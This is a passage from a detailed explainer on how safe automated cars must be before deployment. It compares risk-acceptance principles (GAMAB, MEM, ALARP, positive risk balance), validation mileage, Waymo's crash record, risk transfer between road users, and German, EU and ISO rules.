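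They would let the overall rate rise one standard deviation above the trend when automated cars first appear, and require it to be three below the trend once all cars are automated. In between, the market share determines the mix:

f(automated) ≤ f(trend) + σ × (1 − µ) ÷ µ − 3σ

One line of the published derivation adds the 3σ where it should subtract it, but the final formula and the text are consistent. The authors assume that automated driving spreads about as fast as electronic stability control did. The trend rates below follow from their results:

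| | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 9.5% | 100% |
| Trend for human drivers, per km | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit for automated cars, per km | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit compared with the trend | About 50% higher | About 50% lower |

The limit equals the trend when a quarter of the cars are automated. Below that share, the formula allows automated cars to be more dangerous than human drivers, which rule 2 of the German ethics commission does not. At a market share of 1%, the formula alone would allow them about seven times the human accident rate, but the separate limit for users would prevent this.

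The harm this permits depends on how quickly the cars spread. If their share rises along an S-shaped curve from zero to 100% over 30 years and traffic stays at its 2016 level, a fleet exactly at society's limit throughout would cause about 150 additional fatal accidents in the first ten years. Fewer fatal accidents in later years would offset these by about year 18. The limit for users would roughly halve the early excess.

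Even if nobody would notice 23 additional fatal accidents a year, they may not be acceptable. A standard deviation measures how much the statistics fluctuate, so a limit based on it would allow more additional accidents in a country whose figures vary more, even if the danger were the same.

The later limit depends on a long extrapolation. Once automated cars are common, nobody can observe what the accident rate would have been without them, and the authors report that the decline in accidents has slowed. If human driving stopped improving after five years, the limit for year 30 would require a reduction of about 75% rather than 50%.

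### How far a fleet has to drive

Showing that a car meets any of these limits takes a very long distance. By the formula used earlier for validation targets, 95% confidence requires about 3 divided by the permitted rate, provided that no fatal accident happens on the way:

| Limit | Distance without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| Users (GAMAB plus MEM) | 1.4 billion km |
| GAMAB | 2 billion km |
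| MEM | 4.8 billion km |
| Society, after 30 years | 10 billion km |
| Other road users, at full market share | 48 billion km |

A car that meets the limit can easily fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 2 billion km without a fatal accident. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one fatal accident happens, the developer needs 3.1 billion km in total to reach the same confidence.

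Kalra and Paddock made this problem widely known in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as US drivers. Test fleets were then so small that driving this far would have taken many years. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* gets a similar result of about 300 million miles, starting from one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Both distances are shorter than the 2 billion km for GAMAB, mainly because German motorways are much safer per kilometre than the average US road.

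Engineers can reduce the distance by testing the parts of a system instead of the whole car. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first approved Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss none, one and two. Allowing for the small sample, the engineers estimate their failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake only if two sensors fail together:

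(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate, so the method needs a hundredth of the data.

All of this saving comes from the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds all three in one encounter out of 10,000. The true probability of failure is then about ten times the estimate, yet 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such failure. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures, and engineers still need to know what can blind several sensors at once.

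### Waymo's record

In June 2026 Waymo reached 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Sataua reports the company's main result, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's published data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

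The benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with a serious injury or a death. It finds 95% fewer of these, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58. The true reduction is probably at least 85%, allowing for chance in so few crashes. A few cases may be missing because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.

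*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also finds a lower crash rate, using different methods. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The researchers could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures and no federal rule requires them to.

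None of this establishes the rate of fatal accidents. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At Koopman's rough rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 fatal crashes over the same distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one-in-four chance of having one or none. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) similarly argued that the number of deaths over 96 million miles would be mostly a matter of chance.

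Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, although Teoh and colleagues found none in the reports up to the end of 2024. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, including one in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Acceptance criteria based on total harm include these crashes regardless of fault, as does Waymo's comparison.

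The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to drive on, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that were not hit, so the same exclusion applies to human drivers and Waymos. But an automated car that stops in the wrong place is the kind of new danger to other road users that Junietz and colleagues wanted to limit separately.

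The record also provides very little evidence about motorways. Waymo compares only surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. Even if all 437 million km had been driven on German motorways without a fatal accident, that would be less than a quarter of the distance needed to show that the GAMAB limit is met.

### Pooling miles from different software

Waymo adds up the miles from all its software releases. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the total. Waymo answers such objections by saying that studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' products, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data would make the results less certain.

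The total can hide a bad release, even though the cars drove over 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Suppose a new version has injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers and covers 5 million miles before anyone withdraws it. It would cause about 19 injury crashes instead of three or four, but the overall reduction would only drop from 82% to 81%.

The time needed to judge a single release depends on the kind of crash. At about 17 million miles a month, the fleet would need less than a month without a serious-injury crash to show that a release causes fewer of them than human drivers. For fatal crashes, at Koopman's rate, it would need about a year and a half without one. If Waymo changes the software more often than that, it can never prove from driving alone that the current version kills fewer people than human drivers. It can prove only that a series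 of versions did, and argue from other tests that the latest is no worse.

### Limited introduction with monitoring

Nobody can prove the fatal accident rate before launch, so Junietz and colleagues recommend not requiring that proof. A manufacturer would still follow the safety standards and test the car in simulation, on closed courses and on the road. It would then sell only a limited number, record accidents and near misses, publish the statistics and correct faults with software updates, which could be compulsory. The small fleet keeps the risk to other people low, so the uncertainty falls mainly on the users.

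Suppose the system is ten times as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 4,000 km a year, would then cause one fatal accident about every three years, while a million such cars would cause about 60 a year.

Evidence also accumulates slowly with the small fleet. The 5,000 cars would take about a century to cover the 2 billion km needed for the GAMAB limit, whereas a million cars would take six months. Monitoring therefore has to start with less serious events. Human drivers have an accident with light injuries every 12.5 million km, so data from the small fleet could show in just under two years that it had no more of these accidents per kilometre than human drivers. That would not establish its rate of fatal accidents. In Waymo's data, serious injuries fell by more than injuries in general, but the opposite could be true of another system.

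An early accident can also end the experiment, whatever the true accident rate is. If the 5,000 cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, there would be a 3% chance of a fatal accident in the first year. If one happened, the observed rate would be 33 times the GAMAB limit, although a single accident would be very weak evidence that the cars were that dangerous. The authors expect press coverage to be decisive in such a case. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that helped to end programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the other, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

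California's November ban on Waymo's freeway rides shows that monitoring can lead to action before anyone is injured. Nobody had been hurt in the recent incidents, but the ban lasts until the company can show that its cars respond safely to roadworks and emergency vehicles. According to Sataua, Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, changed its cars and gradually resumed from late July. The limits per kilometre would not have triggered the ban, because they count only fatal accidents.

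The authors use aviation as a precedent for limited introduction. They cite Airbus's accident statistics for four generations of airliners, from the early jets to aircraft with fly-by-wire controls that keep the pilot within safe limits. Each new generation at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. So few of the new aircraft were flying at first that the overall accident rate did not visibly rise. The authors conclude that the aviation industry relies on strict reporting and correcting faults, rather than proving statistically that a new aircraft is safer before introducing it. They expect automated cars to follow a similar course.

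Some of the early peaks may be due to chance. At the current rate of about one fatal accident in ten million flights, a new aircraft type that makes a million flights a year would average one every ten years, so a single accident would push its rate for that year to ten times the average. Chance alone is less likely to have produced the same pattern with every new generation.

The precedent also fits cars imperfectly. Airliners still have a crew to supervise the automation, and an airliner crash mostly kills people who chose to board, while an automated car also endangers people in other vehicles. Airlines also take years to replace their fleets, so investigators have time to find faults while few of the new aircraft are flying. A car company can send new software to every car overnight, so it would have to try each major release on a small part of its fleet first to get the same protection.

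## Lower total harm with higher risk for some people

Most of the limits in the motorway example apply to averages, so a fleet can meet them and still make the roads more dangerous for some of the people on them. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry typically argues that an expected fall in total deaths is enough to justify deployment. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

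1. A death counts the same whoever dies and however it happens.
2. Automated cars would cause fewer deaths in total than human drivers do.
3. The only alternative to deploying the cars as they are is to leave people driving as they do now.
4. Deployment therefore saves lives, and a regulator who refuses it lets people die unnecessarily.

Anyone who accepts all three premises will find it hard to reject the conclusion, but Koopman and Widen describe cases in which at least one premise looks wrong.

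### Moving risk onto one group

Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case in which automated cars halve total road deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. If human drivers killed 1,000 people a year, five of them at school buses, automated cars would kill 500, and deaths at school buses would be 100 times higher. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that such an extreme pattern is unlikely. They took the idea from a real crash in which a car with its automation switched on hit a child leaving a school bus.

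They also quote a less extreme example from Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians face more risk so that car occupants can be safer. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer and expect the public to reject it, especially if those put at greater risk are a vulnerable group such as children or people with limited mobility. Under the first premise, this objection has no weight, because only the number of deaths matters, regardless of who gains and who loses.

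Evidence that risk has shifted onto some people can be hard to interpret. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. As Koopman and Widen note, the Tenderloin also has some of the city's heaviest emergency traffic, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if they drove equally well everywhere.

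### Negligent driving behind a good average

In the stop-sign case described earlier, pedestrian deaths fall by 90% and rolling stops cause all the remaining deaths. Every pedestrian may be safer than before, so the objection is to how those deaths happen. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Courts judge drivers by what they did in a particular crash.

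A supporter of the net argument could answer that rules for judging individuals need not apply to a decision about a whole technology. But the third premise is also false here, because the company could make the cars stop. Tesla had to do this in 2022, when it recalled almost 54,000 cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The regulator can choose between cars with and without the fault, so a comparison with human drivers doesn't justify leaving it in. If nobody could remove the fault, the objection would be much weaker, because refusing the cars would mean ten times as many pedestrian deaths.

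Counting only the crashes for which a car is legally at fault can also make it look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that other drivers hit them from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. In their example, the driver behind is legally at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to have fewer crashes than human drivers, both in total and among the crashes for which they are at fault.

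There is also a better alternative in the case of a risk subsidy, where new safety equipment masks the computer's worse driving. In the earlier example, replacing average cars with automated ones saves ten lives out of 100, but replacing them with the same new cars without the automation saves 25.

### One fault in every car

The second premise depends on someone knowing the total harm. A fleet's record may be a poor guide to it if all the cars run the same software. For example, automated cars might kill 500 people in an ordinary year instead of 1,000, but with a one in 20 chance each year of a faulty update that kills 10,000. Such updates would add an average of 500 deaths a year, which would cancel the whole benefit. There would still be a 77% chance of five years passing without one, and recorded deaths would then have fallen by half.

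Waymo's trouble with school buses is a milder, real example. The company recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because it could make them pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 such incidents in one school year. Software was not always the only cause. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin passed a bus after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus and nobody crashed.

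In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency will examine whether Waymo's software fix for the school bus violations was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, adds that the query is not a finding and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not show whether the fix was adequate, because the query concerns only how the vehicles behave around school buses.

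### Which criteria catch which fault

| Fault | GAMAB | MEM | ALARP | Positive risk balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk transfer | No, if the total is no higher | Only if someone's risk exceeds the ceiling | Only if a proportionate measure would reduce the risk | No, if total harm falls |
| Negligent driving | No | Only above the ceiling | Yes, if the repair is cheap enough | No |
| Risk subsidy | Only if the reference car has the same equipment | No | Partly, by requiring practicable improvements to the computer driver | Only if the human baseline has the same equipment |
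| Fault across the fleet | Only if the risk estimate includes it | Partly, through the stricter limit for large accidents | Yes, if precautions such as gradual updates are practicable | Only if the forecast includes it |

GAMAB permits risk transfer because "globally" refers to total risk. Goodall's cars would meet this criterion, although the French guidance on offsetting would require their developer to justify the higher risk to pedestrians.

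MEM limits each person's risk but allows increases below that limit. If ten million children use school buses, 500 deaths a year among them give each child a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is five times the original limit of 10⁻⁵, so the cars fail MEM. Smaller transfers of risk can pass. In a country of 100 million people, Goodall's 100 extra deaths might raise the number of pedestrians killed from 400 to 500 a year. The average person's yearly risk of dying as a pedestrian would rise from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is still half the original limit.

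ALARP deals best with the stop-sign case because it requires developers to make a cheap repair however good the system's average safety is. Koopman and Widen want regulators to apply ALARP or absence of unreasonable risk to each behaviour separately. They would combine this with a positive risk balance, compliance with industry safety standards, and a ban on transferring net risk to vulnerable groups.

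### Rule 9 and the vaccination analogy

For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving forbids choosing victims by age, sex or other personal features, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. It also states that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. But it states that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

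The commission had to reconcile a ban on offsetting lives with programming that minimises victims. It started from a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. Under this judgment, the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft, even to save more people on the ground. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explains in TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies* that programming a car is different because the programmer writes general rules without knowing who the victims will be, whereas the state can identify the aircraft's passengers.

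The commission thought such programming could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It would then have been in the eventual victims' interest too, before anyone knew who they were. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. It still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of the people already in immediate danger.

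All this concerns programming for emergencies. For licensing, rule 2 requires only less total harm, and rule 9 does not require a licence to reduce everyone's risk. But the same reasoning applies well to licensing, because the regulator does not know who will die either, and people whose own risk falls have a reason to agree in advance.

The words "in equal measure" ask for more than this reasoning needs. Vaccines protect some people much more than others, and it is enough that everyone gains something. Goodall's cars fail even this weaker test. In a country of 100 million people, the average person's yearly risk falls by ten in a million as a car occupant and rises by one in a million as a pedestrian. If risk is proportional to how much people ride and walk, the net changes are:

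| Person | Change in yearly risk of death, per million |
|---|---|
| Rides and walks an average amount | −9 |
| Rides an average amount, walks five times the average | −5 |
| Never rides in a car, walks twice the average | +2 |

Most people are both car occupants and pedestrians, so they would have reason to accept these cars, but someone who never rides in a car would not.

Letting someone whose risk rises veto the licence would be hard to defend. A new bypass raises the risk for people who live beside it, and few would call it wrong for that reason alone, whereas refusing to license Goodall's cars would mean 900 more deaths a year. The vaccination argument supports a weaker requirement than a veto. A net fall in harm needs little further defence if everyone gains, but if some people lose, the regulator should at least require measures to protect them, such as lower speeds where many people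 walk.

### No category of road user worse off

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by 14 experts advising the European Commission, is stricter. Its first recommendation is that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, and that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face a higher risk. Under this recommendation, less congestion or pollution cannot compensate for more injuries.

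The test applies to each new model or update, so a developer cannot hide a bad release in the average of its fleet. The experts also compare automated cars with conventional ones that have the same safety features, which shows when the benefit of those features is offsetting risk added by automation.

Goodall's cars fail this test, but the cars in the school-bus example might pass. If human drivers kill 600 pedestrians a year and the automated cars kill 500, all of them children at school buses, the risk to pedestrians as a category has fallen. The shift in risk onto those children would be visible if they were assessed as a separate category.

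Narrow categories produce false alarms, however. If human drivers kill an average of five people a year in each of ten small groups, and an automated fleet lowers that average to four, each group still has a 21% probability of six or more deaths in a given year by chance alone. The probability that at least one group appears worse off is about 91%. A regulator would need several years of data, or a plausible cause such as cars that fail to recognise stop arms, before concluding that a group was in more danger.

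The experts would also let manufacturers use automated cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars could drive more cautiously around them. The experts give traffic rules less weight than Koopman and Widen do. The experts suggest that a car might mount a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, while Koopman and Widen want companies to lobby for changes to rules they find too strict.

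Members of the public accept some redistribution of risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they had to imagine being in the self-driving car and so raised their own risk. They gave cyclists only slightly more room than a car with one occupant. If cars drove like this everywhere, people travelling alone would bear more risk than people travelling in groups, so the reduction in risk would not be "in equal measure".

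### The cost of waiting

Every additional condition can delay cars that would save lives. In 2017, Kalra and Groves estimated the effect of such delays in the United States. They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. In some scenarios, the difference exceeded half a million. Over 15 years it was in the thousands, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

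The early cars save some lives immediately, and experience from driving them makes later cars safer sooner. Road crashes killed about 35,200 people in the United States in 2015. If automated cars did all the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, about 3,500 more people would survive each year. Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection. It is weaker against pausing to repair a particular fault, which may take weeks instead of decades. Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. At Koopman's rate, human drivers would have about one-sixth of a fatal crash over that distance. Stopping the whole fleet for a month to repair its behaviour around school buses would therefore add very little to expected deaths, even if the cars never had a fatal crash. The increase would be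 much larger for a fleet that did most of a country's driving, or if repeated pauses slowed the technology's development.

### How safe people want the cars to be

The number of lives saved in these forecasts depends on people using the cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, warn that cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still cause many crashes, and that the public might overreact and refuse to use them.

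The study surveyed 549 people in South Korea and compared their answers with those of 499 people in an earlier Chinese survey. Each participant judged a series of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. The death rate that a given share of participants would accept was on average 5.5 times as high for human driving as for self-driving in South Korea, and 4.7 times as high in China. This confirmed the earlier finding that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For injuries, the ratios were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4.

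Half of the Korean participants accepted a yearly risk of death of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ from self-driving cars, close to the updated MEM limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The match may be a coincidence, because the figure for Chinese participants was only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Half of the Koreans accepted no more than 10⁻⁵ from human drivers, although the actual risk on Korean roads was more than eight times as high. People evidently put up with more risk than they say is acceptable, so their answers are a doubtful basis for a legal limit.

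*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) partly attributes the demand for self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver to people's inflated opinion of their own driving. In the paper's first US survey, only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A car would have to be about three times as safe as the average driver to match that supposed skill. Respondents were also less willing to ride with a computer than with an equally safe human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

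A later British survey found less extreme demands. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes the survey, in which the consultancy DG Cities questioned 1,000 people in December 2024. About 37% would use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57% would use one that was slightly safer, and three in four would use one that was much safer. A careful driver is safer than the average one, so these results do not directly contradict the demand for a four- or fivefold improvement. In a second survey, support for introducing the vehicles almost doubled when they were expected to reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged.

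Many respondents did not know how dangerous the roads are. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, while the official figure was 29,711. If automated cars halved the official figure, about 14,900 people a year would still be killed or seriously injured, which is more than the average guess for human drivers.

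## What standards, regulations and developers require

STRMTG's factor of 0.2 roughly matches the four- or fivefold improvement that survey participants wanted. Outside France, standards and laws mostly let the manufacturer set the number. They differ in what the manufacturer must compare the car with and who reviews the result.

### ISO 21448: the developer chooses

ISO 21448 has a clause on specifying acceptance criteria for residual risk, so developers who follow the standard have to choose some. A note to its definition of "acceptance criterion" gives a maximum number of incidents per hour and ALARP as examples, but the definition does not mention positive risk balance, GAMAB or MEM (ISO, 2022). The guidance on setting criteria draws on all four principles, and the bibliography includes EN 50126-2, the railway standard that explains GAMAB, MEM and ALARP. ISO does not require or favor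 any of the four.

One of ISO's examples works like GAMAB on a small scale. Lane-keeping assistance sometimes steers when it should not. Drivers already cope with sideways gusts of wind, so a developer might limit the effect of unwanted steering on the car to that of a comparable gust. The comparison covers a single effect, not the total risk. It also relies on a driver to correct the steering, so it does not apply to a driverless car.

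Under the ISO standard, safety is acceptable only if no hazard poses an unreasonable risk. A developer whose cars crash half as often as human drivers must still show that each hazard, such as braking for no reason, is rare enough on its own. The standard excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers, so meeting its criteria is not enough to establish a positive risk balance that includes harm from hacked cars.

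### From an industry paper to ISO/TS 5083

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), a white paper that Koopman and Widen quote, made positive risk balance the overall goal. Wood, Robbel and colleagues, who worked for eleven companies including BMW, Baidu and Intel, wanted automated cars to be better than the average human driver at avoiding or mitigating the more severe hazards, within the same operational design domain.

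Their goal also covers the moments just before and after the car returns control to a person. Otherwise, a developer could leave out a crash that happened two seconds after a Level 3 car returned control in a difficult situation.

Wood and colleagues would accept a slightly negative balance in rare scenarios if the balance across all situations stayed positive. Suppose objects falling off lorries cause 1% of fatal crashes, and an automated car is twice as likely as a person to crash in this situation. Total fatal crashes would rise by 1%, which a 2% improvement elsewhere would more than offset. ISO 21448, which considers each hazard separately, would still require the developer to justify the weakness.

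The companies meant the paper to contribute to an industry-wide standard, although each reserved the right to deviate from it. ISO published a revised version in December 2020 as a technical report, ISO/TR 4804. The report kept the term "positive risk balance" and linked it to the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do.

ISO/TS 5083 replaced the report in May 2025. According to the scope published by BSI, it gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, based on published safety principles and "top-level safety objectives". The scope contains no comparison with human drivers. It also exempts systems already in operation or under development when ISO published the document, including most robotaxis now on the road.

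UL 4600 and PAS 1881 both centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Both refer to ALARP. PAS 1881 grew out of British trials of automated vehicles, and British employers already had to meet ALARP for risks at work. UL 4600 comes from the United States and does not set a minimum level of driving performance. A developer can base the argument on ALARP, a human benchmark or both, and an assessor judges whether the argument holds.

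### EU law: no more dangerous than manual driving

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis in a defined area and lorries on a fixed route. It defines "unreasonable risk" more precisely than ISO does. Risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

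This is GAMAB with human driving as the reference system, so a robotaxi exactly as dangerous as the manually driven taxis it replaces would pass.

The manufacturer then defines its own acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them. It must consider accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology. These can lead to different limits. Accident data include crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars, so they usually give the most lenient limit, while the state of the art might require a sensor that no human driver has. The regulation does not specify how to weight them.

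A footnote gives a figure that manufacturers could consider, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours), based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than comparable transport.

Converting the figure to kilometres means dividing it by the average speed:

| Average speed | Deaths per km | Distance per death |
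|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h (slow shuttle) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 150 million km |
| 25 km/h (city robotaxi) | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 250 million km |
| 50 km/h | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 million km |
| 100 km/h (motorway) | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion km |

At 100 km/h, the limit is about a third below the rate of fatal accidents on German motorways. In a city it allows four times as many deaths per kilometre as on a motorway, which may be fair, because city streets have more pedestrians and junctions. But the limit allows more deaths per kilometre for any slow vehicle, whatever makes it slow. If a robotaxi spends half its operating time waiting with the system switched on, and the manufacturer counts those hours, its average speed drops from 25 to 12.5 km/h and the deaths allowed per kilometre double.

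The figure can also conflict with MEM. Junietz and colleagues' motorway user spends 40 hours a year in the car. If the car put only that user at risk, the user's yearly risk at the limit would be 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the original MEM ceiling but above the updated one. For someone who rides 500 hours a year, it would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the original ceiling.

Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the limit takes 30 million hours without a death, according to the formula used earlier for validation targets. Until 2026, EU rules allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. Running ten hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need five and a half years to accumulate those hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would probably cause about three deaths in that time.

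*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting this cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It left the figure of 10⁻⁷ and the manufacturer's duty to define the criteria unchanged. It added stricter rules for valet parking, which limit the car to 30 km/h and require it to avoid every collision with anything in or entering its path in the direction of driving. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. This is practical in a car park because an authority can list most of the situations a slow car will meet there.

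### Which crashes an EU vehicle has to avoid

The 2022 regulation also contains requirements for single situations. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, TTC, is at least

TTC = v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2

The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. Here v is the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other, and β is its maximum deceleration, which the regulation assumes to be 6 m/s². The automated vehicle takes ρ = 0.1 seconds to begin braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking force.

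The first term comes from the braking distance. A vehicle braking from speed v to zero at a rate β travels v² ÷ 2β, a distance it would cover in v ÷ 2β seconds without braking. The other two terms allow for the delay before full braking.

At a closing speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the limit is 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 20 metres. If a car cuts in with a smaller gap, the regulation does not require the automated vehicle to avoid hitting it. The requirement to avoid a collision also applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

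A person could not meet this requirement. For traffic approaching a junction, the same regulation assumes that drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. With that delay and the same brakes, a driver would need 2.8 seconds, or a gap of 39 metres, to avoid a crash. For gaps between 20 and 39 metres, the regulation therefore requires the automated vehicle to avoid crashes that such a driver could not avoid.

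At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h can therefore comply with this rule even if it slows only to 30 km/h before hitting a child who runs out from behind a van.

Manufacturers may deviate from these parameters if they document their own assumptions and show that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk. Data from vehicles in service must then support those assumptions.

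### What German law kept

Germany's act on autonomous driving came into force in July 2021, four years after the ethics commission's report. Section 1e, which the act added to the Road Traffic Act, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to human life. If every option endangers people, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

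These requirements follow the commission's rules for emergencies, especially rule 9. Section 1e does not include rule 2's condition that automated driving must cause less harm than human driving. A system designed to reduce harm in a given emergency may still get into emergencies more often than a human driver.

The EU regulation contains the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and also bars the vehicle from prioritising the people inside it over those outside. It requires only that the overall risk be no higher than with human driving. Neither text therefore makes the commission's "diminution in harm" a legal duty.

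### The UN's competent and careful driver

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to bring it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

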